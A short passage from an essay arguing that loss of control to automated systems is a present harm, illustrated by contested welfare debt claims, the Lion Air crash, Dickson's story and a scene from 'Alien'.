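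The critics also assume that loss of control is a future problem, separate from present harms. The welfare recipients in *The Chancellor Trap* couldn't contest what a computer claimed they owed, and the Lion Air crew couldn't find out what was pushing their aircraft down. In both cases, a system that nobody would call intelligent had taken control of something essential away from people. The critics are right that *The Terminator* doesn't help anyone recognise such cases, but Dickson's story does, and so does the scene in *Alien* where Ripley stops asking the computer about the monster and asks what the company has ordered.
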